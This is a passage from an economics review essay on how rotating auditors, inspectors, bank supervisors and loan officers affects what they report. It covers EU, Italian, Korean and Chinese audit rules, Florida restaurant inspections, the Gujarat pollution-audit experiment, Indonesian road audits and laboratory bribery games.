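Federsel estimated that a new audit firm raised the share of new topics by 18 percentage points and a new partner by 3, after allowing for company size, losses, audit fees, country and other differences. The effect was similar for compulsory and voluntary changes and lasted only for the year of the change.

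Most of this change came from replacing some topics with others. On average, new firms added about one topic per client and dropped slightly more than one, while the total number of topics rose by less than a tenth of a topic in the main estimate. European firm rotation therefore seems to shift scrutiny between items, much like the rotating restaurant inspectors in the earlier model, and partner rotation seems to do so only slightly.

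A new partner changes so little partly because EU law requires the senior members of an audit team to rotate gradually, and because the new partner inherits the firm's methods and files. But partners also have their own habits. Federsel cites a British study by Rousseau and Zehms (2024), which found that the matters auditors report for a new client come to resemble those they report for their existing clients. The resemblance was stronger between clients of the same partner than between clients of the same firm.

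A company that knows its next auditor could therefore read that auditor's published reports on other clients and guess what the auditor will ask about. That would be evaluator-specific preparation, and the disclosure rules have made it easier. Federsel's data can't show whether companies do this, because auditors list the topics that deserved attention, whether or not they found anything wrong.

The new firm may also not be very different from the old one. Of the 555 changes of firm, 398 were from one Big Four firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC) to another, and these firms may well share blind spots.

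### Two kinds of rotation in Italy

Italy already required companies to rotate audit firms, and in 2006 it began requiring partner rotation too, which let Horton and colleagues study the two together. They examined 1,100 yearly observations on 227 non-financial companies from 2006 to 2012, including 74 required changes of partner within the same firm and 76 required changes of firm. Because a new firm always brings a new partner, they estimated the effect of any new partner and then tested whether a new firm added to that effect.

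Horton and colleagues found that their three measures of manipulation were 26% to 36% lower in years with a new audit partner. Changing the audit firm as well did not lower them further. Share returns also followed reported profits more closely in years with a new partner, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Returns followed profits less closely when the firm changed too. The result for investors disappeared when the researchers compared only the rotation year with the year before it, but the measures of manipulation were still lower.

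The Italian result can be compatible with Federsel's finding that new firms mattered a lot and new partners hardly at all, because a new partner may be stricter about the same topics while a new firm asks about different ones. The Italian result is the most favourable to rotation of those described here. Because its measures came from published accounts, it is equally consistent with companies behaving better and with new partners refusing figures that the old ones had let through.

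This doesn't mean that Italy could safely abolish firm rotation. A partner may be stricter because another firm will arrive within a few years, and the partner's good results would then depend on the firm rule. Horton and colleagues raise this possibility but say they can't test it, because Italy has never had partner rotation alone. If auditors feared exposure, one might expect better accounts in the last year before a change of firm, but they did not find this.

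Cameran and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that incoming Italian audit firms charged 16% less than normal and worked 17% more hours in the first year. If both figures apply to a typical client, the firm earned about 28% less per hour. Abnormally high fees in later years more than made up for the discount. The quality of reported profits was lower in a firm's first three years with a client than in later years, so Cameran and colleagues concluded that the Italian evidence does not support compulsory rotation. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Florio's description of Italy as a success.

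Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory audit firm rotation and audit quality*, found that auditors became less willing to accept optimistic figures in the last three years before a compulsory change. They may have feared scrutiny by their successor, or they may have known the client better in the seventh to ninth years than in the first three. Horton and colleagues point out that these data can't separate the two explanations. Both studies describe how auditors changed during their time with a client, but neither shows that a company reported more honestly because it expected a new auditor.

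There are other signs that first-year audits are weak. Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears over auditor rotation* reports that researchers at Bocconi University in Milan found Italy's stock market regulator was more likely to caution an audit firm in its first year with a client than in any other. Federsel reports that de Jong and colleagues (2020) recorded that opinion in the Netherlands had become more favourable to firm rotation, but also that first-year audits might be more prone to error. A company that wanted to hide something might therefore have its best chance in a new auditor's first year, when the auditor is supposed to be sharpest.

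Limiting the tenure of both partners and firms creates a further problem. If a partner leaves after six years and the firm must leave after nine, the next partner has only three years with the client and little time to benefit from learning the business. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2025) examines this effect of the Italian rules.

### Taking the choice away from the company

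South Korea's first attempt at firm rotation let companies choose their next auditor, and researchers disagree about the results. In Federsel's summary, Kwon and colleagues (2014) found no effect on audit quality. Kim and colleagues (2015) found higher quality after compulsory changes than after voluntary ones, and evidence that new auditors took a fresh look in going-concern opinions, which assess whether a company can stay in business. The comparison between compulsory and voluntary changes partly reflects opinion shopping. If some companies change voluntarily to find a more lenient auditor, compulsory changes will look better by comparison even if rotation doesn't improve audits.

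The present system deals with opinion shopping more directly. For three years out of nine, a Korean company under the rule has an auditor that it did not choose and can't replace with a more obliging one. The assigned auditor has no quasi-rents beyond the third year that depend on pleasing the managers.

The timetable is public, however, so the auditor and the company can both prepare for the change. An auditor in the sixth year knows that the successor will owe the company nothing, and so has an unusually strong reason to insist on corrections before leaving. The company also has a reason to clean up its accounts, or to move doubtful transactions into the years when it can still choose who examines them. Better accounts in the sixth year would therefore be welcome, but they could reflect either lasting honesty or window-dressing. A researcher would have to check whether the improvement lasts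 into the next period when the company can choose its auditor.

### Leaving a year early

Auditors can also game the rotation rule itself. Chinese audit partners must leave a client after five years. Researchers at South China University of Technology, Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Miami University found in *Audit partner tenure management and audit opinions* (2025) that a considerable number of partners left voluntarily in the fourth year and returned one year later. This interrupted the relationship on paper, so the partners avoided the compulsory rotation.

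These partners were significantly less likely to issue a modified opinion in the last year before they left and in the first two years after they returned. The quality of the clients' reports declined during the same periods, so better accounts can't explain why the partners issued fewer modified opinions. Leniency seems a much more likely explanation, although the rule may not have caused it. Partners who arrange to come back to a client are probably closer to its managers than most, and might have been just as lenient without the rule.

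The partners who filled in during the gap did not produce better audits either, although earlier studies had found that audits improved in a new partner's first year after a compulsory change. One plausible reason is that a stand-in who expects to hand the client back to a colleague within a year has little to gain from exposing that colleague's mistakes.

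## Inspectors and bank supervisors who take turns

Inspection reports are easier to interpret than audited accounts because the inspector alone writes them. Public agencies also keep a record of every visit, which lets researchers compare what different inspectors found at the same place.

### A new inspector in the kitchen

Jin and Lee studied 426,831 inspections of 60,976 Florida restaurants by 358 state inspectors from July 2003 to March 2010. The inspectors arrived unannounced, usually less than twice a year, and checked 55 items ranging from food temperature to fire exits. On about a quarter of visits, the inspector had never been to the restaurant before. Inspectors on a first visit reported an average of 9.36 violations, 27% more than the 7.38 reported by returning inspectors.

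Reported violations jumped when a new inspector arrived, dropped sharply on that inspector's second visit, and then barely changed until the inspector changed again. For items the state classed as critical, such as sewage and rodents, violations fell by about 18% of the average count between the first and second visits, and by less than 1% between the second and third.

The pattern does not appear to come from the agency sending new inspectors to dirty restaurants. Jin and Lee found that a bad report made a change of inspector slightly less likely, and the gap remained when they isolated changes that followed from inspectors retiring or joining the service nearby. They also reject corruption, because only 1.6% of regular inspections led to a fine, a separate branch of the agency set the amount, and a restaurant willing to pay a bribe would want to do so on the first visit. These arguments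 are weaker against ordinary friendliness, which involves no payment and takes time to develop. But most of the drop in violations came at once, and it should have been gradual over several visits if growing friendliness were the main cause.

### Catering to an inspector or fading attention

Two explanations remained. Restaurants may have catered to the inspector they expected, as in Jin and Lee's model. Or inspectors may have searched everywhere on the first visit and later looked mainly where they had found problems.

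To separate these explanations, Jin and Lee used each inspector's whole record to estimate their strictness in each of the state's three categories of violation. If restaurants cater to their inspector, the number of extra violations found on a newcomer's first visit should depend on how much stricter the newcomer is than the predecessor. If a returning inspector's attention fades, a newcomer should find more violations even when the two are equally strict.

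Jin and Lee estimate that when a new inspector generally reports 65% more critical violations than the previous one, catering to the more lenient predecessor adds only 1.9% to the number the new inspector finds on the first visit. They found no such effect for risk factors, a category that includes food handling, and a small effect in the opposite direction for non-critical violations. Being new had a much larger effect. After allowing for differences in strictness, new inspectors reported 17.5% more critical violations, 14.6% more risk factors and 12.7% more non-critical violations than inspectors returning for a second visit.

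Jin and Lee attribute 48% to 67% of the original gap to fading attention, the result of dividing 13% and 18% by 27%. But the original gap was 37% for critical violations and 22% for non-critical ones. Dividing within each category gives a narrower range of about 47% to 58%.

Other details in the records support the attention explanation. Inspectors who had done 30 or fewer inspections reported 18% to 27% more violations than others, and everyone reported about 4% fewer for each inspection they had already done that day.

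The broad categories could still hide some catering. If one inspector cares about clean utensils and another about clean walls, they may look equally strict on non-critical items, although a restaurant would prepare for them differently. Jin and Lee therefore repeated the analysis for four frequently cited items and again found that newcomers reported more. But the increases for the two non-critical items were 3.8% and 9.0%, compared with 12.7% for the whole category, so catering may matter more for those items than the main estimate suggests. The effect they call attention also includes a response by restaurants. If owners know that a returning inspector will recheck last time's problems, they have a reason to fix those and ignore the rest.

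Comparing one newcomer's first visit with the next newcomer's can help show whether kitchens became cleaner, since both inspectors are seeing the restaurant for the first time. After adjusting for statewide trends, Jin and Lee found that critical violations declined slightly from one newcomer to the next, while the other categories rose slightly. Some repairs of critical violations may therefore have lasted. But the adjustment would also remove any improvement common to all Florida restaurants, and the study has no outside measure such as cases of food poisoning.

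### Random assignment or stricter training

Jin and Lee used their estimates to simulate three changes to the inspection service. In the first, the agency assigned inspectors at random within each district, which raised the share of visits by newcomers from 27% to over 80%. The other two left assignments as they were, but every inspector became as strict as the average inspector in one and as strict as the strictest in the other.

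| Violations reported per inspection | Critical | Risk factors | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual service | 1.62 | 2.54 | 3.75 |
| Random assignment | 1.90 | 2.92 | 4.17 |
| Everyone like the average inspector | 1.49 | 2.53 | 3.50 |
| Everyone like the strictest inspector | 5.02 | 8.81 | 9.38 |

Random assignment increased reported violations by 11% to 18%, almost entirely because newcomers paid more attention. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one had an effect 12 to 17 times as large. Jin and Lee conclude that, for an agency that wants to detect as many violations as possible, random assignment is the better investment only if training inspectors to be that strict would cost more than 12 to 17 times as much.

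That comparison probably makes training look more effective than it would be. Florida already required 120 hours of training in an inspector's first year and 20 hours in each later year, and its inspectors still differed enormously. The strictest of 358 people is also an extreme case, and training may not be able to make others as strict. Random assignment has a drawback too, because inspectors normally work near home and would have to travel further. The simulations also count only the violations that inspectors report, so they can't show which policy would make restaurants cleaner.

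### Bank supervisors on a fixed timetable

Unlike Florida's restaurants, which could rarely predict a change of inspector, many American banks know years ahead which agency will examine them next. A state-chartered bank answers to both its state's banking department and a federal agency, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). After a 1994 law meant to reduce red tape, the two agencies generally took turns examining each bank every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks. The arrangement covers only banks that were in good condition at their last examination.

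Both supervisors apply the same rules and rate banks on the same scale, CAMELS, from 1 for the soundest to 5 for the weakest. Because the timetable sets whose turn it is, a bank can't choose the more lenient supervisor, and neither supervisor should systematically arrive when banks are in worse shape. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation to compare the ratings the same banks received from each supervisor between 1996 and 2010.

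"Inconsistent Regulators: Evidence from Banking" describes federal supervisors as about twice as likely as state supervisors to downgrade a bank. Federal supervisors made 62% of all downgrades and state supervisors made 38%, a ratio of 1.6 to 1. The ratio was 2.7 to 1 for banks under the Federal Reserve and 1.5 to 1 for those under the FDIC. State supervisors gave 55% of the upgrades, so the average bank's rating worsened at each federal examination and partly recovered at the next state examination. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for the quality of management, where examiners have the most discretion.

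This effect differs from the one in Florida. Both supervisors keep returning to the same bank, so the gap reflects a lasting difference in strictness more than a newcomer's alertness.

Banks also reported more capital, more overdue loans, higher expenses and lower profits under federal supervision than under state supervision. These changes were small, at 3% to 5% of a bank's normal variation for each extra quarter under federal supervision, and lending grew at the same rate under both.

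Expenses, profits and bad loans began to shift in the two quarters before a federal examination, while capital hardly moved. Agarwal and colleagues call this window-dressing, but they left the estimates out of the 2013 version, so its size is unclear. They report that the early shifts resembled the later ones, which would mean that banks were admitting more bad loans before the stricter examiners arrived, rather than making themselves look better, as the term suggests. A bank might well do that so the examiners don't find the loans first. The bank would then be reporting more honestly than usual, but only for part of the cycle.

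### Were the states too lenient?

Because a difference in ratings doesn't show which supervisor was right, Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks. The gap between federal and state ratings was about 40% wider in states where bank failures were one standard deviation more common. It was also wider where banks had repaid less of the government's financial-crisis aid and where the FDIC sold troubled banks' assets at larger discounts.

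They also found that an individual bank was 40% more likely to become a "problem bank" if the past gap between its harsher federal ratings and its state ratings was one standard deviation larger. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a problem bank is defined as one that supervisors rate 4 or 5, so the test uses old ratings to predict new ones. Failures and asset sales are closer to criterion measures.

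A weak local economy could explain much of the link between lenient states and failing banks, since it makes banks fail and may also make state officials reluctant to be harsh on them. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the links with failures do not establish cause. They found that the rating gap grew by about 50% when state unemployment was one standard deviation higher, which they take as evidence that state supervisors care more about local jobs and credit. Poorly trained state examiners were also more lenient. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the suspicion that examiners go easy on future employers.

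Agarwal and colleagues also compared banks before and after alternation began. Until then, both supervisors had overseen these banks at the same time. After the change, the banks received better ratings and reported fewer bad loans, relative to similar national banks and thrifts whose supervision did not change in this way. They interpret this as a sign that supervision became less strict, because the tougher supervisor now led only half the examinations. The effect of rotation thus depends on what it replaces, which here was more frequent scrutiny by the tougher supervisor.

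The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents the state officials, objected strongly to an earlier draft, arguing in a letter to the researchers that they misunderstood how examinations work (CSBS 2012). State and federal examiners share information, often attend the same meetings and jointly decide the rating in a joint examination, so a rating may not reflect one agency's judgment alone. Supervisors can also change a rating between examinations, and did so frequently during the financial crisis.

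Cooperation of this kind should make state and federal ratings more alike, so it probably doesn't explain the gap. Agarwal and colleagues also got the same results when they excluded the larger FDIC-supervised banks, which state and federal supervisors usually examined jointly. Changes between examinations are harder to rule out as a cause, though the 2013 paper describes them as rare. CSBS had no access to the ratings and said it could not challenge the statistical method.

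CSBS's better objection is that a harsher rating isn't necessarily more accurate. State supervisors may know local conditions better and can often get a bank to fix a problem without downgrading it. CSBS was also right that the paper's opening example, the collapse of Washington Mutual in 2008, involved two federal agencies, so it isn't evidence of how strict the states were.

### Factories and medical device plants

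Multinational companies often hire auditors to check labor conditions at their suppliers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 such audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing company. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations (6.2 instead of 6.5). The auditing company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably didn't send returning auditors to better factories.

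Other features of an audit mattered more than familiarity. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid them, and teams of men and women reported 7% more than all-male teams. Unannounced audits found on average only 0.2 more violations than audits with several weeks' notice, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The largest change came with repeated auditing. After adjusting for returning auditors, auditors found about 0.9 fewer violations in a factory's second audit than in its first, 2.2 fewer in the third and 2.8 fewer in the fourth. Factories may have become safer and fairer places to work, or managers may have developed a general skill at handling auditors through practice. Short and colleagues had no separate measure of working conditions that could distinguish the two. They mention a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting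 a respected labor standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits.

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) does have an outside measure, the recall of faulty products. It linked 4,767 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of American medical device plants to 2,863 recalls over seven years. Inspection results reliably predicted later recalls when the investigator was new to the plant, but predicted them less reliably each time the same investigator returned. The risk of a recall was also 21% higher after an investigator's second visit than after the first, and 57% higher after the third, whatever the inspection result.

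The verdicts alone would not have shown this because, according to Ball and colleagues, investigators with more experience of a plant were no less likely to give it the most serious result. Recalls increased only when the same person made consecutive visits, and the risk fell if another investigator had visited in between.

Siemsen suggested that plants relax their standards once they know the investigator, but the data fit equally well with plants behaving as before and investigators overlooking more defects. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of quality, since a conscientious manufacturer may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, estimates that never sending an investigator to the same plant twice would lead to about 100 fewer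 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. The reduction would be smaller if some of the link between repeat visits and recalls has another cause, which is possible because the FDA did not assign its investigators at random.

### Loan officers who expect a successor

Rotation can also make evaluators more honest about their own work. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) studied a multinational bank in Argentina whose loan officers both managed business borrowers and rated their risk every month. An officer who downgraded a long-standing borrower in effect admitted to managing the relationship badly. The bank's policy recommended that officers hand over each borrower within three years, so officers could tell roughly when a successor might take over.

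During the first two years, officers' ratings became more favorable than those other banks gave the same borrowers. By the end of the second year, borrowers rated 1, the best rating, were as likely to default as those rated 2, after adjustment for the other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, when a handover was likely, the two groups' default rates differed by 28 percentage points. The officers had evidently known more than they had been reporting.

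The same change occurred when the officer ended up keeping the borrower, so the prospect of a successor was enough to cause it. Ratings that a computer produced from financial data did not change in this way, so the borrowers themselves probably had not changed.

Hertzberg and colleagues also tracked how many borrowers the bank later entrusted to each officer. That number fell by 15% after an officer downgraded a borrower in the third year. If a successor exposed the bad news instead, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as great. The successor's own career suffered no such damage if they reported it within the first six months.

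This works only if the bank can tell which officer is to blame for a bad loan. *Costs of Job Rotation*, another study of compulsory rotation among loan officers, points out that much of what an officer knows about a borrower can't be verified. If a loan goes bad after a handover, the bank may be unable to blame either officer, so both have less reason to work hard. The study also presents loan records in which rotation hurt performance under some conditions.

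### Knowing who comes next

These cases differ in how much people could foresee about the next examiner.

| Examined party | What it could foresee | Evidence of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Florida restaurants | Probably the same inspector, on an unknown date | Very small effect of catering to the previous inspector |
| State-chartered banks | Which side would come, and roughly when | Reports shifted in the two quarters before a federal turn |
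| Supplier factories | The date, if the audit was announced | No clear difference between announced and unannounced audits |
| Medical device plants | A new investigator on about two visits in three | Not measured |
| Loan officers | Roughly when a successor might take over | More accurate ratings in the third year |

The contrast between restaurants and banks only weakly supports the earlier prediction that people tailor their effort when they know who is coming, because the stakes also differed. A restaurant rarely paid a fine after a bad inspection, while a bank with a poor rating could pay more for deposit insurance and have trouble getting a merger approved. Restaurants might have catered to their inspectors more if bad inspections had carried heavier penalties.

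Rotation was sometimes still useful when people knew it was coming. The loan officers became more candid because they knew a successor would take over, and the banks may have admitted bad loans for the same reason. In both cases, whoever came next was likely to uncover the same facts, so hiding them was riskier than reporting them. But a restaurant that knows the next inspector never checks the refrigerator can hide problems there without that risk. Knowing who the next examiner is therefore encourages honesty only about what that examiner is likely to find.

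Jin and Lee, and Agarwal and colleagues, could only infer motives from the timing of changes in violation counts, ratings and quarterly financial reports. A bank's staff may report more bad loans before a federal examination because they fear the examiners, or because they find the loans while preparing the files. Hertzberg and colleagues also had to infer motives, but they could compare officers who had more to lose with those who had less. The oldest quarter of the officers, whose reputations were presumably settled, did not change their ratings as a handover approached.

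## Randomized and laboratory experiments on assigning auditors

The researchers who studied inspection records had to work with assignments that an agency or company had already made. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a regulator let economists assign auditors at random. The economists then measured the pollution that the auditors were supposed to report.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit yearly environmental audits. Each plant hires and pays a private audit firm. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which can punish violations. The rules already required rotation, since no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could also strike off auditors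 who filed false reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that regulators, auditors and plants all considered audit results unreliable. A plant typically paid about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, but taking the required samples at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently filling in figures without measuring anything.

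The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. A random 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers', ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

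Near the end of the second year, the engineers made the same repeat measurements at a sample of plants that had chosen their own auditors, who did not know that anyone would check their work. The results for dust from boiler chimneys show how the two kinds of audit differed.

| Share of dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that chose and paid their auditor | 73% | 19% |
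| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

At the plants that chose their own auditors, the auditors reported 7% of readings as above the limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit. The engineers' readings did not, as they would have if plants were cleaning up exactly as much as the law required. Plants knew the audit date in advance and may have run more cleanly that day, which would explain some lower readings, but hardly why the auditors reported fewer very low ones than the engineers did. An auditor who invents a figure has good reason to choose one that complies but isn't low enough to stand out.

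Across eight air and water pollutants, auditors chosen by the plants reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers' measurements justified. The new system cut that gap by 23 points, reducing false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants assigned to them than at plants that had chosen them. The improvement therefore did not depend on attracting more honest auditors.

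### Lower emissions at the dirtiest plants

About six months after the last audit visits, survey teams measured emissions at 408 plants from both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group increase the overall estimate, which falls to 0.11 when the top 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine because the same plants had long records of violations.

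The Gujarat experiment provides stronger evidence than published company accounts, which reflect the conduct of both managers and auditors. The gap between an auditor's reading and the engineers' repeat reading measured the auditor's honesty, while the later survey measured the plant's conduct independently of the auditors' reports. Because plants were assigned to the new system at random, the difference in emissions is also unlikely to come from an earlier difference between the groups.

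But the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance, and the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The board's penalties probably explain this. When its inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so in less than 10%. More honest reports gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up, but plants slightly over the limit were still unlikely to be punished severely.

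The experiment can't show how much of this came from assigning auditors at random, because the same plants also got central payment, repeat measurements and, later, pay for accuracy, and the sample was too small to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An assigned auditor whom nobody checks can still take money from the plant. An auditor who is checked but depends on plants for repeat work still profits from a reputation for leniency. And an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of sampling probably won't take the samples.

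### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) randomly chose which villages would be guaranteed an audit of a public project. The experiment covered 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road, in a program that typically gave each village about $8,800. The government's audit agency normally had a 4% chance of checking a village's project. Before construction began, 283 of the villages learned that the agency would definitely audit their project and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

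To estimate how much money disappeared, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. They combined these quantities with local prices and wages to work out what the road had really cost. The research team also built four short test roads to learn how much material is lost in honest construction.

In villages without a promised audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on the road's main items was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. Olken puts the average reduction at about eight percentage points, although one estimate for the road alone, which compares villages within similar groups of subdistricts, was 4.8 points and could be due to chance. The threat of an audit appears to have been enough, because villages that auditors had already visited during construction did no better than villages still waiting for them.

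Almost a fifth of the money still went missing even when an audit was certain, probably because audits rarely led to punishment. The auditors found some fault in 90% of the villages, but most of the faults were procedural, such as missing receipts, which seldom prove theft.

The auditors examined the accounts and the construction site but did not look at whom the officials had hired. In villages expecting an audit, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of the project head were 14 points more likely. On average, about 30% of the households surveyed had someone working on the project. The officials may have replaced some of the stolen money with jobs for their families. If so, this was worse than what Jin and Lee's model of restaurant inspections predicts, which is only that items nobody checks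 are neglected.

Officials who expected an audit might instead have wanted workers they could trust. Olken tested this by looking at villagers who belonged to many local groups, since they should also have been trustworthy, and found no clear increase in their employment. Officials' relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken calls the evidence for favoritism suggestive but far from definitive.

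In some villages Olken also encouraged residents to act as examiners by distributing hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Missing wages fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, but missing materials, a much larger part of the budget, did not fall. Workers at the meetings had more reason to ask about their own pay than about materials. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, built on this experiment and found that residents' participation reduced missing spending only in villages without an official audit. Adding a second group of examiners may therefore achieve little where a credible first group is already checking.

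### Rotating officials in a bribery game

Neither field experiment isolates the effect of rotation. A laboratory game can, because experimenters can change the pairs while keeping the players' earnings and the risk of punishment the same.

*Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999, a working paper published as a journal article in 2004) tested the German government's plan to rotate officials in sensitive posts. Students in Bonn played firms and officials for 30 rounds, with instructions that never mentioned bribery. In each round, a firm could offer an official up to 9 talers, the game's currency, and an official who accepted received three times the offer. The official then made either an honest decision or one that favored the firm. Favoring the firm cost the official 6 talers and each of the 16 other players 3. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that the firm and the official would lose all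 their earnings and have to stop playing.

| What happens in the round | Firm earns | Official earns |
|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest decision | 36 | 36 |
| Bribe of 6, decision favors the firm | 48 | 48 |
| Bribe of 6, honest decision anyway | 28 | 54 |

These figures leave out any losses caused by other pairs. In a single round, an official who has accepted a bribe earns most by keeping it and giving nothing in return. In a lasting pair, the firm would probably then stop offering bribes, so the official has a reason to return the favor. When the pairs change every round, a firm cannot reward a helpful official or stop paying an unhelpful one.

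Abbink compared 54 players in changing pairs with 36 players in fixed pairs from an earlier experiment. With changing pairs, the average offer was 1.65 talers instead of 2.93, and officials chose the harmful decision in 14.3% of rounds instead of 43.3%. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to reciprocate. Some bribery continued even though a firm and an official rarely had reason to expect to meet again soon.

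The fixed pairs came from the earlier experiment, so players were not randomly assigned to the two groups, but the software and rules were the same. A more important limitation is that the players were anonymous. In real government, a firm can ask other firms whether a new official takes bribes and keeps promises, so an official's reputation may survive a transfer.

Later experiments suggest that rotation affects officials more reliably than firms. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries returned favors less often when the pairs of firms and officials changed, and German firms also offered fewer and smaller bribes. In Špalek (2020), where officials had committed themselves to returning bribes, rotation did not reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions.

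### Rotating auditors in the laboratory

A lasting relationship between an auditor and a client can have benefits that one between a briber and an official lacks. *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements* (Dopuch, King and Schwartz, 2001) compared four sets of rules in a game between managers and auditors: no requirement, a minimum time that managers had to keep an auditor, a maximum time, and both a minimum and a maximum.

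*Essays on Experimental Audit Research* (van Elten, 2018) describes a 25-round game with a four-round limit under rotation. In each round, the auditor learned privately whether the manager's investment was highly profitable and then reported on it. Managers benefited from favorable reports and could dismiss an auditor, who then earned nothing for at least one round. Auditors who misreported what they knew faced a fine.

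Auditors were less willing to issue biased reports under both sets of rules that required rotation. When rotation was not required, many managers chose to keep the same auditor, and these auditors reported more favorably. But managers who kept their auditors also invested more, so rotation may have made reports more honest while reducing investment. Van Elten objects that the auditors in this game reported only to managers, so an honest report may show that the auditor wanted to avoid a fine rather than to inform outside investors.

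Van Elten also describes an experiment by Wang and Tuttle (2009), in which auditors and clients bargained over the value of an asset. Auditors cooperated less with their clients when they had to change clients after three rounds. But an auditor who lost a client almost always found another within a round, so auditors had little reason to fear displeasing a client even without rotation.

In van Elten's own experiment, 240 students played a game that included an investor, whose interests the auditor was supposed to protect. The experiment varied whether auditors rotated and how much power they had over managers. Auditors and managers who stayed together formed closer relationships, as supporters of rotation would expect. But when auditors had enough power, these relationships led to better protection for investors, and auditors became more willing to reject a bad outcome. The benefit disappeared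 when auditors had too little power.

Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey (2015) studied what auditors believe about their clients. In their game, as the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) describes it, a cheap audit was the auditor's best choice if the manager reported cautiously and the worst if the manager reported aggressively. Aggressive reporting was the manager's best choice if the audit was cheap and the worst if it was thorough, so each player had to guess what the other would do.

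In an experiment by Piercey and colleagues, rotation improved audits when the auditor believed the client was honest but made them worse when the auditor believed the client was dishonest, according to Weaver's *The Debate Continues Over Mandatory Auditor Rotation*, an accounting firm's article. One possible reason is that a suspicious auditor who stays can test the suspicion against the same manager's later choices, while one who rotates has to start again. Piercey and colleagues concluded that compulsory rotation can be counterproductive because it inhibits skepticism, according to the Isenberg School of Management, where Piercey taught. That conclusion matters most if auditors are already suspicious, as they should be under professional standards. A regulator who thinks auditors trust their clients too much could use the same experiment to argue for rotation.

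### Relationships, pay and checking the checker

Abbink's experiment gives the clearest evidence on the effect of breaking a relationship, because the payments and the risk of punishment were the same in both groups. Dopuch and colleagues' result is harder to attribute, because their rotation rule ended the relationship and also removed the fees an auditor could hope to earn from the same manager later. Since van Elten found that close relationships could improve audits, the loss of future fees may have mattered more than the loss of familiarity.

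False reports were common under Gujarat's old system even though the rules required plants to change audit firms after three years. Each plant still chose its next firm, so an auditor known for leniency could expect work from other plants. Players in Abbink's laboratory game were anonymous and couldn't build such a reputation. The comparison is imperfect because plants may not have obeyed the three-year limit, but it suggests that rotation does little when the examined party picks the replacement.

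Auditors in Gujarat began to earn more for accuracy at the start of the second year. Reported pollution at plants with assigned auditors then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend, with no similar jump at the other plants. This comparison was not randomized, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump. Higher pay alone probably does not explain the auditors' honesty. Audit firms working under both systems had the extra income whichever plant they visited, yet they reported fewer violations at the plants that paid them directly.

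Some evidence also suggests that checking auditors works by itself. When the engineers began to repeat measurements at plants that chose and paid their own auditors, audit firms that had recently been checked this way reported more accurately at these plants, even though their appointment and pay had not changed. Duflo and colleagues treat this finding as tentative. Olken's experiment supports the more general point that a credible check changes behavior, but its auditors checked the people who spent the money, and the experiment did not vary how closely anyone checked the auditors.

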